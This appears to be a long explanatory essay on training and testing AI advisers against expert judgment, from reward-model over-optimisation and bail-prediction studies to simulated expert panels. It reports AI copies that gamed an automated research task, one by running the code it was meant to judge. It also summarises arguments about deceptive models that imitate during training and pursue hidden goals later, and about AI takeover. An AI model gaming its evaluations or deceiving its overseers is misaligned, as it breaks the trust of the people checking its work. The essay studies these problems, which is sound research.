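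They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a curve of this shape accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. Because the formula depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, going from 1,000 to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. A small set of ratings therefore gives you much of the improvement that a far larger set would, if you stop optimizing in time. For best-of-*n* sampling, *K* is at most ln *n*, which suggests there's little point in generating many more candidates than you have relevant comparisons.

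In both experiments, the gold model supplied the ratings and also defined the truth, so the experiments measure only the reward model's mistakes. Real experts also make mistakes, which would add to the reward model's.

Rubrics have the same problem. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical rubrics, with a cheap, weaker model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, a much stronger judge used physician-written rubrics to grade the model's answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the weaker judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. No physician graded the answers, so the stronger judge's scores are themselves a stand-in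 for expert ratings.

Their remedy is to ignore a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. With about half of the criteria ignored, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. But the best scores during training were fairly similar with and without the remedy, so stopping at the right moment would have given most of the same benefit. Knowing when to stop requires a better judge than the one used for training. Providing that judgment may be the best use of a scarce expert, since she would need to grade only a small batch of answers now and then.

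Another option is to collect new ratings of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. This slows over-optimisation, though according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round helps less than the last.

### Learning from outcomes

A model trained on outcomes isn't limited by the experts' ability. As Cunningham notes, programs that learned backgammon, chess and Go by playing against themselves didn't need to imitate anyone, because the computer could determine who had won.

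For most kinds of advice, outcomes are harder to learn from than they are in a board game. An outcome may arrive months after the decision, and because it is a single result for a long series of actions, it is hard to tell which actions deserve the credit. The methods Li and colleagues describe also rely on comparing several attempts at the same task, so they yield little information if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

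Nobody would let a model try thousands of treatments on patients to see what works. Past records are safer to learn from, but they show only what happened after the decision someone made. A bank, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. In hospital records, a strong drug can look harmful because doctors gave it to the sickest patients. The choice of outcome also matters, because a model rewarded for keeping hospital readmissions low could learn to advise against readmitting people who need it. Where few outcomes are available, they are probably better used for testing than for training.

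### Learning from a weaker teacher

Sometimes the people who can supply labels know less than the model could work out for itself. A district might have only junior generalists to label cases that call for a specialist. In weak-to-strong training, researchers study this with a small model in the place of the people. The small model labels examples, and a larger one learns from the labels. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

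PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct answers. With a teacher score of 60%, a student score of 81% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is 21/30 = 0.7.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a lot about the subject from ordinary text and mostly needs the labels to identify the task. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified learner. It also draws on experiments from 2023, which found that training has to stop early, before the student starts to copy the teacher's mistakes. Results were better when the student was first trained on unlabelled text about the task, which is easy to arrange in most fields.

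In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent a week improving four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, neither of which it had been developed for. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results on code worse.

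When Anthropic tried the best method on a full-sized model, Claude Sonnet 4, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Some of the copies had also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

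The copies could also submit every idea to a server that returned its performance gap recovered (PGR), which can only be calculated with correct answers. A team whose only labels come from junior doctors couldn't calculate it. Weak-to-strong training therefore shows that a student model can outperform its teacher, but it doesn't yet show how a team without correct answers could tell which method had worked.

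### Is a pure imitator safe?

The choice of training data may also matter for safety, at least with systems far more capable than today's advisers. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced model trained purely to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the model towards being indistinguishable from people, and an advanced model should get close.

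Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, including Krueger's that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". A learner that favours simple explanations might therefore learn the first, and the surest way to achieve almost any goal may involve seizing control of everyone else's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that the model has to explain all of its data. People work hard on papers and build ever smaller computer chips, but nobody takes over the world first to make sure of the result, so the data rule out that kind of planning. This reply is persuasive for a fully trained model, but less so for one halfway through training, which might have learned to plan in general before it learned how limited people's planning is.

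A second objection adapts a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues about deception. Part of the network might develop its own goal, imitate people during training to avoid being changed, and pursue the goal after release. Cohen and Hutter give two answers. First, this part would have to believe that it runs on a computer on Earth and that its choices will have effects there later. Nothing about predicting human behaviour favours that belief over the simpler one that its world ends with the current computation. Second, the network would also need another part to work out what a person would do. During training, the deceptive part would only pass that answer along, which contributes nothing, so training would tend to turn it into something that improves the predictions. They concede that this second argument isn't conclusive.

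The weakest point is probably the appeal to history. Nobody has had the means to gain total control over humanity, so history can't show what people would do if they had. This is a particular problem for superhuman imitation, because a model that combines the knowledge of thousands of experts might have abilities that none of the people in its data had.

The argument also covers only pure imitation. Most deployed language models are then trained with reinforcement learning, and developers commonly penalise them for drifting from the imitative model they started as. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this penalty wouldn't reliably control an advanced agent. If the imitative model is uncertain what a trusted person would do in a new situation, it has to give some probability to many different actions, so the agent can choose a bad one and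 receive only a small penalty.

Another difficulty, according to Byrnes, is that a pure imitator doesn't keep learning as a person does. A person can get better at a job for 20 years, but the imitator's weights are fixed once its training ends. He imagines a model that learns to predict the moves of a game-playing program as the program improves from random play over a million rounds. To continue that improvement, the model would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what the program achieves by changing its own weights millions of times. He thinks a language model can imitate someone as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself, or at least not well enough to continue for years in a field that its data don't cover.

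To keep an imitator improving, developers would therefore have to add a learning process that changes its weights. It would then no longer be a pure imitator, and the reason for calling it safe would no longer apply, because its behaviour would come to depend on what the added process rewards. For example, an adviser that started by imitating frank doctors and then learned from patients' satisfaction scores might soon stop giving people bad news.

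Some people who replied to Byrnes dispute the premise and argue that a model could learn by keeping notes. One cites software that Sakana AI published in February 2026, which turns a document directly into small changes to a model's weights. Byrnes doesn't count either method as the kind of learning he means. The safety argument might still hold if a model could imitate how people learn as well as what they know, but it is unclear how to build such a model.

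An advice service has an easier option, because its experts can do the learning and the team can retrain the model every few months to imitate their new answers. Retraining takes more of the experts' time, and the model's advice will always be a few months behind theirs.

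## Testing a model when experts set the standard

However a team trains its model, it often has only more expert opinion to test the model's accuracy against. If a panel of radiologists writes the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 90% of them right, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 90%, because its answers will differ from the key wherever the panel was wrong. A model that copies the panel, mistakes included, will score 100%. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with the experts, but no score can show that it is more accurate than they are.

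When testing a model, it helps to know how accurate the answer key is. *TamilEOT* (2026), a data set for training software to detect when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished talking, reports that its labels are about 97.1% accurate, based on one listener's check of 197 clips. A model that scored much higher against these labels would be matching some of their errors. The check was also imperfect, since the listener got three of the clips wrong.

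An answer key made by majority vote can also hide the difference between good and bad performers. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, point out that if experts side with the majority 60% of the time, another expert of the same kind can expect to score only 60%, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 50%. They tested this on 500 chest X-rays, with five radiologists setting the key and three others taking the test. The three were 95% accurate where the five had been unanimous and 63% accurate where the five had split three to two.

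The split cases made the AI models look better than they were. When judging whether a medical device was visible, the radiologists had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) of 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the split cases, the radiologists dropped to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. This makes it easier to see that a model is worse than the experts, but doesn't help much in showing that a model is better, because a better model would add most on the split cases, where the answer key is close to useless.

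The problem can't be solved for a few tasks. Cunningham notes that a sentence means roughly what people take it to mean, so a model can't understand it better than everyone does.

### Better answer keys

Sometimes a stronger test can replace expert opinion as the standard. A radiologist and a model can each say whether a lump on a scan looks cancerous, and a biopsy can show whether they were right. But doctors mostly biopsy lumps that worry them, so the biopsy results will include few of the cancers that doctors overlook. Following the other patients for a couple of years can reveal some of these. The pathologist who reads the biopsy also uses expert judgment, though with much better evidence.

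Another approach is to give the model a harder version of the task than the one people had when they set the correct answers. Cunningham suggests blurring photographs whose content people identified when the pictures were sharp. In medicine, testers could show the model the notes from a patient's first visit and score its diagnosis against the one doctors reached two months later, after all the tests. But artificial difficulty may not resemble real difficulty, so a model that is excellent at identifying dogs in blurred photographs could still be poor at identifying unusual dogs.

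Senior experts can also compare a model's answer with an ordinary specialist's without knowing which is which. This can show that the model beats the ordinary specialist, but it can't expose an error that the seniors share. The seniors may also prefer the better-written answer, so it is worth putting both into the same format first. Elangovan and colleagues would treat even a senior adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise.

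Some questions are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has each specialist say only whether an answer from their own field is wrong. A cardiologist may not know what a patient has but can be sure it isn't heart failure. If there are *K* possible answers and the one ruled out is a random pick from the wrong ones, a model with accuracy *A* will give the ruled-out answer in a share *m* = (1 − A)/(K − 1) of cases. Turning this round gives

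A = 1 − (K − 1)·m

With five possible diagnoses and *m* at 5%, the model's accuracy is 80%. In this example, the method needs nearly five times as many labels as a test with full answers would need for the same precision, and it still requires the specialists to be right about their own fields.

### Catching contradictions

If a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, you can tell it has made a mistake without knowing the weather. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) turns this idea into a general method. The tester finds inputs whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even though nobody knows those answers, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate that relation.

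The first test used chess, where programs are superhuman. Turning the board around doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and nobody can castle. Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any person, scores positions from −1 (lost) to 1 (won). Across 200,000 such positions, its scores for the original and turned boards differed by more than 0.5 in only 0.09% of cases. A few of the differences were enormous, though, and in one position from a master-level game, the move it recommended allowed a checkmate. A search that bred awkward positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

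They also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to make bail decisions about 1,560 real suspects, and altered each suspect's criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail with the original record but granted it with a worse one.

*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) proposes similar tests for hospital software. The tester changes a patient's record in a way that, according to a clinical guideline, should move the predicted risk in a known direction. Physically impossible changes are discarded. Experts wrote the guidelines, so the original problem partly returns. A model that has found an exception to a guideline will fail the test.

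Passing such checks proves little. A model of the 1917 corn judges, who put too much weight on the length of the ear, would have passed nearly all of them. Still, consistency seems to go with accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared the two across a range of language models forecasting real events and found a correlation above 0.9 for some checks. Adjusting a forecaster's answers to related questions to make them consistent improved its results on the checks it was adjusted for, but not on other checks, and did not make its forecasts more accurate. Consistency checks are therefore useful as a warning sign, but much less useful once someone trains a model to pass them.

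### The bail study

Outcomes are the best standard for testing a model because they don't depend on expert judgment. The best-known large-scale attempt to use them concerns bail. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, which researchers can check later.

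In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) collected 758,027 bail decisions from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set aside about 203,000 for a final check, trained their algorithm on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The algorithm builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race. It was trained on what released defendants went on to do, so it isn't an imitative model.

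The judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The judges agreed with the algorithm about most low-risk defendants but disagreed about the riskiest. The algorithm gave the 1% it rated riskiest a 62.6% chance of missing court. The judges released almost half of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

The researchers then simulated a policy of jailing people strictly in order of predicted risk. In the version published in 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that this could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed dates. The same ranking would also have reduced re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, which matters because judges might have been pursuing other aims, such as preventing violence. Adding a rule that the algorithm jail no more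 black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had barely reduced the gains. In data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the estimated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail.

Then they trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions, without using any data on what defendants did afterwards. This is judgmental bootstrapping on a very large scale, and it provides direct evidence about imitation. To compare the two models with the judges, they looked at the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and asked which of them should be jailed next. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed an additional 6.6% of all defendants.

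| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Fall in missed court dates if 6.6% more go to jail | Extra jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 9.9% | 6.6% |
| A model of the judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7% |
| A model of the defendants' behaviour | 20.1% | 2.8% |

Kleinberg and colleagues say that the model of the judges achieved roughly half of the gain. In these figures, it achieved half of the gain measured in jail places and about a third measured in missed court dates. Some of this gain might have come from pooling many judges, so they also built models of single judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and those models also beat the actual judges. The judges, unlike the models, had seen each defendant's manner and clothes, and this seems to have made their decisions worse on average. A model that imitated the judges could not achieve the rest of the gain,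 because it came from correcting mistakes that the judges made consistently.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

These estimates face what researchers call the selective labels problem. Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so the data cover only the people a judge released. The judge may also have relied on information missing from the records. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses the problem as the difference between P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of a bad outcome for a person with characteristics X, and P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance for such a person whom a judge released.

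Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary case. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, know that these predict trouble, and never release a young man who has one. If the records don't mention tattoos, young men will look safer than they are, and an algorithm will recommend releasing the tattooed ones too.

The comparison in the table avoids this problem by choosing people to jail only from those a lenient judge had released, so every outcome it needs is known. It works because the judge who hears a case depends on who is on duty in that courthouse that day, so lenient and strict judges see much the same defendants. One possible flaw is that lenient judges might be unusually good at spotting risks that aren't in the records. The researchers tested this by training a model only on people whom the lenient judges had released. Its predictions were about right for the people whom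 stricter judges had released, so the lenient judges didn't seem to be better at spotting such risks.

The simulated policy is harder to evaluate because it also releases people whom the judges jailed. The researchers first assumed that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They then assumed the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges would have jailed would miss court. Even then, 58% of the estimated reduction in missed court dates and 44% of the estimated reduction in jailing remained. Most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the court records show whether those people missed court.

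According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), this problem arises wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) also uses differences between decision-makers, and it describes an alternative, which is to assume a bad outcome wherever several of them consistently reject a case. That may be the only option when the experts never disagree, but it again treats expert opinion as the correct answer.

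An experiment avoids the difficulty. Suppose judges see an algorithm's advice for a random half of 2,000 defendants. Without the advice, they release 600 people who behave and 100 who don't. With it, they release 620 who behave and 110 who don't. Nobody knows how many people in either group would have behaved if released, but because the split was random, that number should be about the same in both. The judges with advice must therefore have wrongly jailed about 20 fewer people and wrongly released 10 more.

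In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used this reasoning in a trial of 1,891 hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. Giving the judge a risk score based on nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal history did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the score alone would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the judge with a large language model would also have been worse.

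The Wisconsin result doesn't refute the New York estimates, since the Wisconsin score was far cruder than the New York algorithm, which was trained on more than 400,000 local cases. But the New York estimates come from a simulation in which every judge follows the algorithm. In Wisconsin, when given the score, the judge went against its recommendation in about a quarter of cases.

### When the user cannot judge the advice

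Researchers can look for a better answer key for testing a model, but a village nurse who asks a model about a heart tracing she can't read has only its answer. A confident wrong answer looks the same to her as a right one, so if she rates the model's answers, she will mostly reward the ones that sound good.

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed a way to study this called sandwiching. It uses a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get the best answers they can from the model, by questioning or retraining it, without help from the experts. The experts only score the result at the end. If the non-experts can reach expert level this way, the same method might work on a model that no expert can check.

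In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and let them chat with an unreliable language model. The people did better with the model than either did alone, but still fell short of experts. A 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues tried to give non-experts more information by having two models argue for opposite answers to a question about a story the judge hadn't read. Human judges who followed these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without them. But the debaters could quote the story, which gave the judges something to check, and there is no comparable text to quote when the question is a cardiologist's impression of an ECG tracing.

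Centuries of experience with lawyers give another reason for doubt. Even with an honest lawyer, a business owner who knows no law tends to end up with a worse contract than one who does.

The result of a sandwiching test also depends on whose judgments are used to score it. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) had teenagers label medical images with and without AI help. The help appeared to improve their accuracy when their answers were scored against the data set's original labels. But when the same answers were scored against a new consensus of independent radiologists, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. The study can't establish which set of labels was closer to the truth.

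*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* describes a more ambitious idea from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. People who can't judge a model's answers may still be able to judge the rules behind them. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A model could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that it's anything with white pixels underneath it. Both rules fit the photographs perfectly, but a person who has never heard of huskies can tell which is more sensible.

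The proposal is to search for the written instructions *z* that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

Here P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions *z*, and P(y | x, z) is the probability that someone following them would give photograph *x* its known label *y*. The sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Models learn to imitate both kinds of human judgment, because the search needs far more judgments than people could supply. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns from those labels.

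This is a research proposal, and much of it may not work. Searching through all possible texts is hard, and much of what a model has learned, like an expert's tacit knowledge, may be impossible to put into words. One suggested remedy is to replace the text with a neural network whose parts carry labels such as "detects dog ears". People would then have to check that the labels are true, since a snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on the original photographs as a real husky detector.

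### A test plan

An organisation that wants to use a model as an adviser needs a more modest evaluation. It should start with recent cases from the place where it will use the model, because a model that does well on a city hospital's records may do badly with a rural clinic's patients and half-completed forms. The cases have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce memorised answers. Where an outcome or a stronger test than expert judgment exists, the organisation should score the model against it. Otherwise, several experts should answer each case separately, and the organisation should report the model's results for each level of agreement among them.

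Whether a model matches or beats people can depend on how the two are compared. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated an earlier experiment and also found that ordinary people predicted whether defendants would reoffend about as well as algorithms did. On three other datasets, the algorithms did better. The gap was especially large when people weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and judges seldom find out that quickly.

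A model that gives advice should be compared with at least the best specialist and the help people would otherwise get. Suppose that on the same cases a nurse is right 60% of the time, the model 75% and a specialist 85%. The model could be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise see only the nurse, but it would be a poor substitute for a specialist who is available next week. The nurse should also answer some of the cases with the model's help, since that is how the clinic would use it.

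Detecting a small difference in accuracy takes many cases. A test needs about 900 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of telling 85% accuracy from 80%, though usually fewer if the model and the people answer the same cases.

Rare, dangerous cases need to be scored separately. If one patient in 100 has meningitis, a model that never diagnoses it will be right about meningitis 99% of the time. False alarms can also outnumber correct diagnoses when a condition is rare. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that if a condition affects 1% of cases and a doctor agrees with the answer key on 90% of all cases, only about 8% of the doctor's positive findings will match the key.

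A model that makes no errors in a test may still make some later. If its true error rate is 1%, the chance that it makes no errors in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a team that sees no errors in 300 cases can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. (In general, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.) But 300 ordinary patients would include only about three with meningitis, and a model that recognised all three might still miss more than half of such patients. To bring the limit for meningitis down to 1%, the team would need 300 meningitis cases. It could collect these from past records and mix them with ordinary cases, so that neither the model nor the people it is compared with can predict which patients have meningitis.

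## Using simulated experts in place of a panel

Nobody can collect test cases for some questions, such as how often ransomware gangs would succeed if they had a much better AI model, or how far melting ice sheets will have raised the sea by 2300. An organisation that still needs a number can use the Delphi method, which the research institute RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the reasons given, and then revise their estimates.

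Formal panels of this kind are rare because they are slow and expensive. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say that three rounds usually take three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. A 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants took several hundred experts and several years. Qualified people are also hard to recruit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers, and nine accepted. They covered only one of the study's nine attack scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small business, but each still had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, with a range and a reason for every estimate. At five minutes per estimate, that would take the nine experts 75 hours in total.

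A simulated expert is a language model prompted to answer as a particular kind of expert. Lorenz and Fritz reran the ransomware panel with five simulated experts in about 11 minutes. The rerun cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both models from 2025.

### How a simulated panel works

1. The analyst writes down the quantity to estimate, the assumptions and the evidence. For the ransomware panel, this included estimates of the risk without AI and a description of the hardest hacking task the attackers' AI could complete.
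2. Five copies of a language model each receive a persona. One defends networks, one takes malware apart, one researches AI security, one tracks attackers and one is a compliance officer.
3. Each copy gives a best guess, a plausible range and written reasons, without seeing the others' answers.
4. Another copy, acting as mediator, summarises the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower figures, without saying who made them.
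5. Each simulated expert reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.
6. The analyst combines the final estimates, usually by taking the mean, or the median if a few estimates are very high.

In symbols, the estimate of simulated expert *j* in round *r* is

qⱼ,ᵣ = M(Q, E, πⱼ, Fᵣ₋₁)

Here M is the language model, Q the question, E the evidence, πⱼ the persona and Fᵣ₋₁ the summary of the previous round, which is empty in round one. An analyst can change any one of these and run the panel again, which is rarely practical with people. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a version called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) with both human and simulated experts, who also say how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. This is meant to reduce overconfidence.

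Nobody trained these models on the judgments of the experts they stand in for, so the results are evidence about prompting a general model, and only indirectly about training one to imitate experts.

### Questions with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz couldn't score the estimates that matter most, because the true values are unobservable. They instead required that a reliable method do well on similar questions whose answers are known, and that its estimates improve when it gets relevant evidence. They treated sensible reasoning and agreement with human panels only as further support, since human experts can be wrong too.

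For the first test, they used three benchmarks of hacking skill, which report how often various AI agents (models set up to carry out tasks on their own) succeed. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the simulated experts to estimate it from the remaining results and a description of each agent. Five personas answered once, with no summary or revision, so this tested the simulated experts but not the full Delphi procedure.

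| Benchmark | Correlation with the truth, GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1 | Mean error in percentage points, GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1 | Mean error from guessing the average of the other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench (10 agents, 3 kinds of task) | 0.97 / 0.95 | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench (20 agents) | 0.97 / 0.98 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym (23 agents) | 0.91 / 0.93 | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations overstate the simulated experts' skill. Agents find it much easier to patch a known flaw than to detect an unknown one, so guessing only the average for each kind of task gives a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind of task, the simulated experts' correlation averaged 0.71.

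For the second test, Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on Cybench and from 0.92 to −0.40 on CyberGym. Uninformed guesses can produce negative values. Always guessing the average of the other results, for example, gives a correlation of −1, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the rest. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the accuracy, while describing the benchmark alone hardly helped. The estimates evidently relied on the models' existing knowledge of particular AI systems.

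It seems unlikely that the models had memorised the published scores. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench scores without supplying the other results, the mean error was 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, about three to four times as large as when they supplied them.

These were fairly easy questions, though, because the simulated experts could see the scores of many similar agents. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen. Questions about future risks are often like this, since they concern systems or conditions nobody has seen yet.

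The stated ranges were also too narrow. They contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as confidence intervals. Cooke's calibration tests showed that human experts are often overconfident too, so this is more a reason to adjust the ranges than to prefer people.

### Three human panels, rerun

Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three human studies, this time with two rounds. In the first, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated an attacker's chance of developing working malware with the help of increasingly capable AI. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first panel's by 5.0 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both models were closer to the first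 panel than the second panel was, although this isn't a demanding standard when experts disagree so much.

The second was Murray and colleagues' ransomware study, which Fritz also co-wrote. The simulated experts came close to the human medians on probabilities but not on counts. The baseline without AI was 10 attackers, each making 200 attempts a year. With the most capable AI, the human median was 30 attackers, while GPT-5.1 gave 27 and Opus 4.1 gave 175. For yearly attempts per attacker, the human median was 400, while GPT-5.1 gave 310 and Opus 4.1 gave 900.

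Murray and colleagues had tried simulated experts themselves, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because total risk is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage done. If a panel halves its estimates of attackers, attempts and damage, its estimate of total risk falls to an eighth. In some cases the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

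Nobody knows whether the human or simulated experts' estimates were closer to the truth. The human experts made odd mistakes too, and one gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline in the evidence. Murray and colleagues relied on simulated experts for the other eight scenarios and had one human expert check the results for implausible values. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

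In the third study, from 2019, 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both models gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human panel. For 2300, the two models' estimates differed by a factor of 2.6. The published study may have been in the models' training data, but if so, it didn't bring their estimates very close to the panel's.

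Lorenz and Fritz also reran the ice-sheet panel with measurements made after 2018, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%. They present this as a way to keep an assessment up to date. But the new measurements differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 to 0.2 mm, each less than its margin of error, while the median for 2300 with strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a shift of this size is right, and a glaciologist might reasonably think it far too large. Checking how a model responds to new evidence therefore has to include whether the size of the change is justified.

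### A misread question

One of the ransomware questions shows how the discussion round can go wrong. According to the evidence sheet, 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The human experts took the question about the average ransom to mean the average among victims who pay. On each model, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all ten started within 6% of $550,000.

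In the original run, one Opus 4.1 persona interpreted the question as the human experts did and answered $575,000. After the summary showed that its estimate was unusually high, it lowered the estimate to $275,000. The same persona on GPT-5.1 kept its estimate, reasoning that the others had probably included the chance of payment in theirs.

On Opus 4.1, the mistake was visible only in the reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer, and not in the reasons submitted to the panel. The gap was obvious to Lorenz and Fritz because they had a human panel's answers for comparison. Without those answers, an analyst's only warning would have been one dissenting estimate, which had moved about three quarters of the way towards the others in the second round.

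### Do five personas make a panel?

If all five simulated experts run on the same model, they probably share many of its errors, and adding more of them will help little, just as with human experts who all trained together. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, and the difference between models fell only to 4.4. So most of the diversity came from the choice of base model, and most of what the personas had added disappeared after the summary.

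Replacing the five security personas with five identical "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional forecasting record) changed the malware estimates by only 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Opus 4.1. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between base models rather than by the final-round spread.

Personas make more of a difference when experts are asked for open-ended opinions. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that they widened the range of opinions on all seven models tested. Using a broader set of personas helped more than giving each one a longer biography, which added little. This is compatible with the ransomware result, since a malware analyst and a compliance officer may raise different points and still settle on the same number. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*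 (2026) reports that a system called DeLLMphi takes another approach, showing each simulated expert examples from a different superforecaster.

Discussion may be more useful when the base models differ. Murray and colleagues tried a second round with five personas on a single model and found no significant improvement. But in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchanged short messages in a simulated chat room, and in all four studies their answers after discussion had a lower error than the average of their first answers. Test questions can also be used to set each model's weight, which *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* found most useful when a model failed in some subjects but not in others.

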